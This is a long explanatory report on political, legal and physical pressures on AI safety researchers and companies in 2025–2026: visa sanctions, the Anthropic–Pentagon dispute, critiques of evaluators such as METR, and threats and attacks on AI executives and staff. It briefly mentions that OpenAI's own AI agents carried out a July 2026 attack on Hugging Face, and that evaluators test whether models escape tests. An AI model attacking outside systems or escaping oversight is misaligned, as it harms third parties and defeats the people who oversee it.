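On December 23, 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans over their work on online speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content on social media and AI platforms. Ahmed, a permanent resident with an American wife and child, was the only one of the five living in the United States. He risked arrest and deportation, while the others risked being turned away at the border.

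Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organizing efforts to pressure American platforms into censoring and punishing views they opposed. In an interview published in Dawn as *Tech campaigner decries US ‘punishment’ after visa sanctions* (2026), Ahmed said the government was punishing him for his research and for urging lawmakers and regulators to act on it. The State Department's word, "coerce", is a strong one for a nonprofit that has no power to fine a platform. CCDH's campaigns could cause people to lose their accounts or audiences, but asking a legislator to regulate a company is ordinary political speech.

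Ahmed sued on December 24, and the next day Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from detaining him without a hearing, according to Dawn's *Deportation of UK social media campaigner blocked* (2025). That order protected him for more than eight months, but in that time no court decided whether the government had violated his rights.

His case then failed because of a ruling about Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia University student and permanent resident who had organized pro-Palestinian protests and whom the government was trying to deport. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a judge was wrong to step in before Mahdawi's case had gone through the immigration courts. Mahdawi can still bring his free speech claim to a federal appeals court afterwards, AP (2026) reported. Lawyers for Mahdawi and another student had argued that the students had little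 hope in the immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department.

On September 8, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit for the same reason. She said Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that she had no jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She left the restraining order in place for five more business days. Ahmed responded in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026). There appears to be no later public report on whether he appealed or whether the government has tried to detain him.

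One of Ahmed's opponents also finds this outcome troubling. sayerji (2026), one of the twelve people CCDH labeled the "Disinformation Dozen" in 2021, is suing over what he considers government-backed censorship. In *The Courthouse Closes on Imran Ahmed*, he argues that the dismissal vindicates neither Ahmed nor the government, because no judge has ruled on the substance. He also notes that appeals courts disagree. One reached the same result as the New York court in January, while another reached the opposite one two days after the Mahdawi ruling. None of these decisions binds the federal courts in California, where many AI researchers work.

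CCDH had done much better against a company, Elon Musk's X, which sued it over reports about hate speech on the platform. In March 2024 a federal judge found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech and dismissed the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, but that law gave Ahmed no protection from deportation.

None of the five was an AI safety researcher, but many in the field work in the United States on visas, a weaker legal status than Ahmed's permanent residency. The International Fact-Checking Network had said it was "deeply concerned" by reports that the State Department had told staff to deny visas to people who had worked in fact-checking and content moderation. Some safety researchers held such jobs before moving to AI.

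### Changes at the US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The institute also ran a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that worked on ways to test AI.

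The institute's position weakened soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Reuters reported that the institute's staff were not part of the American delegation. Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, a category that covers recent hires. New offices like the institute have many recent hires, but it isn't publicly clear how many of its staff eventually lost their jobs.

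In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST's new research agreement for consortium members dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they were asked to contribute, and gave priority to "reducing ideological bias". An academic who wanted to keep working with the government could still study how models fail, but had a reason to describe the work differently. Someone studying whether a model discriminates, as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had at Google, would have found it harder to fit their work to the new priorities.

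Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the change was smaller than critics feared. An elected government is also entitled to set its own research priorities. There is no public evidence that officials dismissed any scientist at the institute for warning about AI.

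### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where the technology was going. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said were hurting startups.

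Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and pointed to California's SB 53, which the company had supported. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but very few startups. This is a good answer on SB 53, though a different law could still favor the largest companies. The accusation is also more plausible against Anthropic's staff, who own shares that could gain from a rule that hurt competitors, than against a university researcher with no stake in any AI company.

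The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) compared them to social media companies' content moderation teams, known as "trust and safety" teams, which he said had censored conservatives. He called the evaluators "unfireable EA minders". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Sacks predicted that whenever the evaluators didn't get their way, they would tell the press that the company was risking humanity, and the public would celebrate them as "whistleblowers".

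He had a reasonable question about accountability, since somebody has to choose the evaluators and be able to replace bad ones. But his prediction would apply equally to an evaluator who exaggerated and to one who had found a serious danger. A reader who accepted it would have a reason to dismiss a warning about a real danger before seeing the evidence.

Some White House officials had a different complaint, that the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The two objections are hard to satisfy together. If a company could not fire its evaluators, they would depend on it less, but Sacks opposed that restriction.

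### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

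The designation went further than a dissatisfied customer's decision to stop buying, because it also barred the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Hegseth separately ordered contractors to do no business with Anthropic at all, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

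Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance' in criticizing the government", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors.

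On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. He also raised the possibility that a restricted model could shut down during an operation.

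Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. A hidden switch that lets a supplier disable a weapon is a plausible security threat, but the department can see a limit written into the contract in advance and plan around it. Under the majority's reading, the department can also treat other developers' contractual limits as supply chain risks.

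Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic was a risk because its terms ruled out things the department needed, such as weapons development (as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He described broader limits than the two Anthropic says it insisted on. Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This weakens the argument that the model was too dangerous to rely on, though the military may have had no replacement ready.

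Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. In their filing, they argue that the department reached its conclusion before it found reasons for it. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination on March 3. The officials also warn that no company can keep a promise to build AI safely if the department can blacklist companies for any safeguard it dislikes.

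In its own petition, filed on October 13, Anthropic similarly argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and adds that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The administration replied in November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)).

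*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the government by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses. Companies that publish their researchers' worst findings may notice that an opponent can use those findings against them in court.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court is likely to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. As of early December 2026, the court did not appear to have decided.

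The designation punished a company, and no public evidence shows that the government targeted any individual researcher at Anthropic. The designation could still affect researchers through their employers. If one safety limit can cost a company billions of dollars, researchers will probably find it harder to persuade management to adopt another.

### The Foundation for Freedom Online's report

The Foundation for Freedom Online is an American advocacy group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. Its founder, Mike Benz, was a prominent critic of the Stanford Internet Observatory. The group turned to AI on September 21, 2026, with *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, which argues that people who once tried to control speech on social media are now trying to control AI.

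The foundation describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups produce alarming incidents, and donors subsidize the journalists who cover them. The resulting fear, it argues, helps the same safety groups gain power over the companies. The foundation names METR as one such group.

Its most detailed evidence concerns Aviv Ovadya, founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of options for handling Donald Trump's account, including delaying his posts by seven days, limiting how often he could post, and requiring people to answer comprehension questions before seeing posts that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on a program that offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

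These facts support part of the foundation's argument. Ovadya moved from one field to the other, and the OpenAI program asked how chatbots should treat public figures and disputed opinions, which is a question about speech. The comprehension test would also strike many people as condescending. But the foundation leaves out context when it summarizes his proposals as "special censorship measures". Facebook had suspended Trump at the time, and Ovadya was suggesting alternatives to both a ban and full restoration. Some of them would have let Trump post again.

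One adviser's career also can't show what a whole field is doing. The foundation adds that Ovadya wrote for a journal linked to the National Endowment for Democracy, which receives federal money to promote democracy abroad, and that the endowment has published work on AI policy. This shows a shared interest in the subject, but not that the endowment directs AI safety research.

The charges against METR in the foundation's summary are mostly about association. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has supported open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Barnes's views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether a model can break into a computer. The RAND connection is weak evidence of partisanship, because the Trump administration was running the federal government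 in September 2026.

The weakest suggestion is that safety groups produce the alarming incidents. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own agents carried it out. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in July, a month before METR published its findings.

Critics have a stronger case when they point to personal ties between evaluators and the companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published five days before the foundation's report, adds that Christiano led the organization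 that METR split off from and was once Amodei's housemate.

METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. People in the industry also point out that AI research has always been a small field, and that former company staff know best how to test the models. These replies address the accusation of being paid, but a marriage or an old friendship can influence judgment even when no one is paid. METR could address this by publishing such ties with each investigation and keeping the people concerned off the relevant cases.

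METR does not appear to have replied to the foundation's report itself, and there is no evidence that any official has acted on it. But the report came out while the White House and the companies were discussing who should check AI systems, and an evaluator with a reputation for partisanship could lose that work.

The comparison with disinformation research is also imperfect because the two groups examine different things. The Election Integrity Partnership reported posts that people had written, so a mistake could silence a citizen. An evaluator who checks whether a model will help make a weapon or escape from a test is examining a company's product. The two kinds of work are more similar when evaluators judge political bias or misleading answers. The foundation's worry about speech is more reasonable in those cases, and it would apply equally to a government that told researchers to look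 for "ideological bias".

### Congress and other countries

No congressional committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed an AI safety group the way the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford. The nearest American example is a November 2024 letter in which Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department about possible foreign influence on American AI policy and questioned whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. No public action against the group appears to have followed.

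Jordan's committee turned to AI in March 2025, when it asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, for five years of records about limits on what AI systems produce. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls the requests subpoenas, but other news reports described them as letters. Jordan wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed the companies to censor AI. The requests covered the companies' discussions with third parties, so an outside researcher's emails to a company about harmful or biased answers could have ended up with the committee.

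Some members of Congress have supported the researchers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on new models until independent oversight exists. Their party was in the minority, so they could not compel him to answer.

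In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a change similar to the American one. The institute continued to test frontier models, and there is no public sign that the government used the change to punish anyone.

There appears to be no documented case of China punishing a researcher for warning about the dangers of AI. This is weak evidence that no such punishment has occurred, because Chinese media could not freely report it and a researcher under pressure would have good reason to keep quiet. The Chinese government does control AI researchers in other ways. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Such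 advice makes it harder for Chinese and American safety researchers to meet.

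## Threats and violence around AI companies, 2025–2026

Companies and governments put pressure on researchers through contracts, courts and budgets. Since late 2025, a few people without those powers have turned to threats and violence, mostly against the companies that build AI. This section distinguishes attacks, specific threats and hostile talk. An attack is a use of force, and a specific threat is a statement that a particular person or building will come to harm. Hostile talk online ranges from anger at AI executives to praise for someone else's crime.

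The two clearest attacks hit the homes of a chief executive and a city councilman. Most of the specific threats were against executives or company staff in general. No publicly reported attack or threat from this period singled out a safety researcher for their safety work. But a man who threatens to burn down OpenAI's headquarters also threatens the safety researchers who work there.

### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

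Stop AI, a small activist group in Oakland, wants to ban the development of artificial general intelligence. Its members repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024 and 2025, and several went on trial for it. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down those offices after an internal alert about Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders. The company told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and avoid clothes with its logo. A member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity" at that point.

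Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces a statement in which Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The statement said that he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. When members found his home unlocked and empty on the morning of November 21, they also warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

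Accounts of what Kirchner said differ. Stop AI wrote that it knew of no specific threat. The San Francisco Standard later reported that callers had told police he was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Both accounts are secondhand, and Kirchner has not publicly answered either. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest, but only because he had missed a hearing that day in the case over the blocked doors. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

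The feared targets were OpenAI employees in general. In an earlier interview, Kirchner had called "the work of the scientists" at the company a danger to his family, so researchers were probably part of what angered him. He did not distinguish between researchers who make models more powerful and those who study how to make them safe.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home and the gunshot two days later

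At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set an outer gate on fire but injured no one. Less than an hour later and about three miles away, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that guards told investigators he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and said they had recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

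Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was responsible for both incidents. The state charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The district attorney said the state charges carried a sentence of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, although neither federal charge is a terrorism offense.

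The prosecution's main evidence of motive is a document that police say Daniel Moreno-Gama was carrying. It discussed "our impending extinction" and called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reports that the document listed names and addresses of apparent executives, board members and investors. Authorities notified these people as a precaution but said they saw no specific threat against any of them. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, only the excerpts in the criminal complaint were public in April, so it isn't clear whether the list included any researchers.

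Moreno-Gama denies all the charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was in a state of acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial. There appears to be no public report of the outcome.

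The FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". State prosecutors say Moreno-Gama traveled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, according to Courthouse News. A person can prepare carefully while acting on a delusion, so evidence of planning doesn't rule out psychosis. His mental state could affect whether a court finds that he intended to kill and how it sentences him.

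Police have also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call suggests that she knew where he was staying, but it is very weak evidence that she knew what he was planning.

At about 3 a.m. on April 12, a passenger in a car fired one shot near Altman's home. Police traced the license plate, seized three guns and arrested two people in their twenties on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) counts this as a second attack on Altman but offers no evidence of a motive. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* calls it a separate incident near the property. That fits the evidence better, because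 negligent discharge would be an odd reason for the arrest if police thought the two had shot at Altman's house on purpose.

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who supported a new data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his son were inside. The attack was plainly political, but its target was a local official rather than anyone who builds or studies AI. That month's incidents have no demonstrable ties to one another, according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*.

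### Threats to company staff

San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records seen by The Wall Street Journal. The three lesser-known incidents the Journal describes from those records all involve Anthropic. News outlets have since reported a fourth, from August.

| When, in 2026 | What happened | Who was at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
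| April | A man who had applied for a job under a fake name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children, as "punishment" for the supposed theft of his work | Staff and their families | Police classed it as a terroristic threat but made no arrest; he said he did not want to hurt anyone |
| April 15 | A man followed an employee into the lobby, told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone | An executive | No violence and no arrest |
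| June | An Oklahoma man seeking a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol | Anyone at the office | Anthropic reported him to police |
| August 14 | A user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei in his sights | The chief executive | Anthropic told police five days later; no arrest or charge, and he said he was joking |

Two of these men had personal grievances, one over a refund and the other over work he believed the company had stolen. The man in the lobby presented himself as passing on a warning, and the record does not show where he thought the danger came from. None of the four is known to have mentioned AI safety research or human extinction. Their cases are relevant to the risks that Anthropic's staff face, but they are poor evidence of a campaign against AI.

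Police records are also an incomplete count because they contain only what someone reported. A company with a large security team will report more than a five-person nonprofit, where a safety researcher might receive similar messages and delete them.

### What the online figures measure

Liferaft, a firm that scans social media and the dark web on behalf of large companies, says digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then declined somewhat in June. Its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that he was surprised by "how bad it's gotten over such a short period of time".

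Liferaft has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Boguslaw (2026) points out in The American Prospect that Liferaft is a subsidiary of Securitas, the world's second-largest security company, and sells monitoring that companies would want if threats were rising this much. The figure may still be accurate, but outsiders would need to see the underlying counts before relying on it. A rise from 10 threats to 70 and a rise from 1,000 to 7,000 are both sevenfold, but they would call for very different responses.

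The definition of a threat matters just as much. In a July report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives, Liferaft analyzed thousands of posts that expressed "anger at AI executives", "opposition to new data centers" or "grievance over the resources these facilities consume". A resident's complaint about a data center's water use would fit that description without being a threat, and it isn't clear whether Liferaft counted such posts toward the sevenfold rise. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which probably set off a burst of angry posts. The figure covers executives and buildings, so it doesn't show whether researchers are in more danger.

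The Soufan Center, which studies security and extremism, gives a more cautious account in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), based on manual reading and automated collection of posts. It found that a "small but growing number" of comments were violent. These most often threatened sabotage of data centers, and some of the most threatening language concerned local decisions about building them. The Center also found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attacker after the April 10 attack. It gives no counts either, but the overall direction agrees with Liferaft's.

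The Soufan Center also cites a study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who suggests that as executives improve their security, attackers may turn to local officials, who are less protected. The same reasoning could apply to researchers who have no bodyguards and whose names are on alarming papers, but no known attack has fit that pattern.

Safety organizations have received some abuse from activists who consider them too friendly to the industry. Stop AI's Twitter account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". It also swore at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. These posts are insults rather than threats, but calling someone a murderer is uglier coming from a group that says AI developers are about to kill everyone.

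### The Zizians

Well before 2025, some Bay Area organizations connected with AI safety worried about violence from a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. LaSota had belonged to the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning that overlaps heavily with AI safety. In November 2019, LaSota and three others blocked the entrance to a retreat center in Sonoma County where the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit close to the field, was holding an event. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four. This is the best-documented case of the group targeting an organization linked to AI safety.

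In January 2025 a landlord in Vallejo, California, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont were killed in separate incidents, and prosecutors charged people associated with the group over both deaths. Neither victim worked on AI. Techdirt's article calls the group a "murder cult" of people who believe AI will destroy humanity, but the charges do not establish that fear of AI motivated either killing. The case gave people who knew the group good reason to fear it, though it doesn't show that AI safety researchers were its intended victims.

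### The dispute over extinction rhetoric

In the Techdirt article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticized predictions of AI catastrophe, argues that these predictions can lead vulnerable people toward violence. If AI is about to kill everyone, any sacrifice to stop it looks small. Kirchner reasoned this way on an October 2024 podcast, saying that activists like him did not care about their criminal records because everyone might soon be dead. He later said that failing to stop OpenAI was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved, a belief that could lead someone to see violence as self-defense.

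After the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt told AFP that "AI existential risk" rhetoric, not worries about jobs or the environment, had radicalized Moreno-Gama. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd is out of control" and that its potential to cause violence no longer seemed hypothetical.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful models, told authorities that Moreno-Gama was not a member. He had posted on its Discord chat server about two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). The Soufan Center says he had joined a pause group and posted regularly on its server. The accounts may differ mainly over whether joining an open chat server counts as membership. PauseAI banned him after the attack and said that violence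 was "antithetical to everything we stand for", according to Artvoice. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, also condemned the violence.

Stop AI also had contact with him. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder, said that he had asked on the group's server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. Moderators replied that they would ban him for it, and he never came back. If her account is right, the group refused to encourage him, but he had thought it might be a suitable place to discuss violence.

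Stop AI reported Kirchner to the police and the companies, as a nonviolent organization should. But in September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, its other central organizer, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". That is hard to reconcile with Stop AI's statement that it wishes no harm on anyone, including people who develop superintelligence.

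Weiss-Blatt and Ball's criticism is stronger when applied to statements like Reichstadter's than to the general claim that AI could cause human extinction. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. If the claim itself incites violence, the heads of the targeted companies have helped spread it. A researcher can say that AI may kill everyone without calling the people who build it murderers or suggesting that someone should shoot them.

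In a blog post after the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently referring to a critical magazine article. He also called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and valid, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In August, Amodei denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason for the public's negative view of AI, and instead blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He was writing about public opinion in general, but his explanation would also apply to some of the anger that turns into threats.

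Better evidence about Moreno-Gama may come from his trial. His messages, searches and online essays could show whether he wanted to hurt people before he encountered predictions of extinction. They could also show which writers he read and whether any had endorsed violence. A psychiatric evaluation might help establish whether he would have fixed on another cause if he had never heard of AI risk. Mauro Lubrano, who lectures on international relations at the University of Bath, objects to calling such attackers lone wolves because, he says, they belong to a "digital ecosystem". Records of who replied to Moreno-Gama, and what they told him, would help test whether that is true of him.

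One trial can't settle whether predictions of extinction make people more likely to turn violent. Researchers would need to compare the rate of violence among people who see those predictions with the rate among similar people who worry about AI for other reasons. With so few attacks, the comparison would be very uncertain. So far, fear of extinction is the stated motive in the most serious attack and was prominent in what Kirchner said before he disappeared. It is absent from the refund dispute, the job applicant's grievance and the Indianapolis shooting. The Soufan Center found that online anger was mostly about wealth, jobs, electricity bills and officials who did not seem to care.

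Evidence that a warning influenced an attacker would be a strong reason to choose words carefully and to condemn violence without reservation. It would be a much weaker reason for safety researchers to stop describing the risks they believe in, since it would not show that the warning was wrong.

### Guards, cameras and police reports

Companies have responded mainly by protecting their leaders. In 2025, 38.1% of the technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection, up from 26.8% in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing the research firm Equilar. Palantir raised its spending by 150% in a year, to nearly $3 million, and Oracle's rose by 85.5%, to $5.6 million. These figures leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the rise came before the attack on Altman's home.

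Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and regularly updates employees on emerging threats, a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal. One member of its security staff wrote online that his job in 2025 was at first to protect Amodei but soon grew to include the founders, other top executives and their families. Ordinary employees mostly get advice. A security professional in Silicon Valley said AI companies increasingly discourage staff from wearing company logos.

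In September 2026, security guards at the campuses of OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike over pay. Their union's president asked how anyone could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home.

Anthropic also says it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" so that it can notice when someone is getting worse. Several people it reported to police were already on its list. This is a sensible way to protect staff from someone who keeps sending threats, since each message may look harmless on its own. The spokesman added that the security team is supposed to calm people down rather than detain them.

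### Monitoring of activists

In September 2026 the news site Cybernews published *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, in which Krištopaitytė (2026) wrote that the company listed activism as a "global threat". The claim comes from an investigation by Boguslaw in The American Prospect, which relied on a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers.

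The advertisement offered a salary of $180,000 to $230,000 for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime, activism and the targeting of AI companies by foreign states. In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, said Samdesk, an outside risk-detection company, had warned Anthropic that the organizers of a planned protest had moved it forward. That gave Anthropic about an hour to take an executive to the hotel by another route and bring them in through a service entrance. A colleague said the goal was to make threat management "predictive and preventative".

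This evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests that might affect its staff and treats activism as part of its intelligence work. It doesn't show that the company keeps files on peaceful activists because of their opinions, or that it has tried to stop a lawful protest. Boguslaw calls the company's approach "pre-crime", a science fiction term that suggests punishing people for things they haven't done, which is very different from rerouting a car to avoid a crowd. Still, Anthropic could have explained how it tells a protester from a threat. It did not respond to Boguslaw's questions, and the account of its person-of-interest process that it gave The Wall Street Journal in July does not explain how it makes that distinction.

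Anthropic's reports to police affect the people reported more directly. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* says that when Anthropic told San Francisco police about the user who had mentioned Amodei and a rifle, its employee refused to show them the complete messages, citing company policy. Withholding the messages gave the user some privacy, but it left the police to judge a possible murder threat from the company's summary, which made it harder for them to act on the threat or to clear the man. Five days also passed before the report, which is hard to explain if Anthropic thought the danger was immediate.

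Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face significant liability if it stayed silent and someone then carried out a threat. But he warned that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel pressure to report people whom the police should not be investigating. In one example of that pressure, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn police about a user who later carried out a shooting, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* reports.

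At least three conversations with Claude reached police between August and early October 2026. Two of them concerned threats to a school and a sheriff's office and had nothing to do with critics of AI. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The company publishes how many government requests it gets, but that count excludes reports it makes on its own initiative, so outsiders can't tell how often it reports users or how many of those reports are mistaken.

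Other firms monitor AI's opponents and sell what they find. Boguslaw found that RANE, a corporate intelligence company, had offered the federal energy regulator a report on hostility to the technology sector, including the role of "misinformation and conspiracy theories". In a later webinar, its analysts warned about violent extremism and also discussed protests by artists, unions and laid-off workers. Kroll, a larger competitor, sells data center operators information on risks that include "activism" and "labor tensions". Wired reported in May 2026 that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were using a new category, "anti-tech extremism", to monitor lawful speech and assembly.

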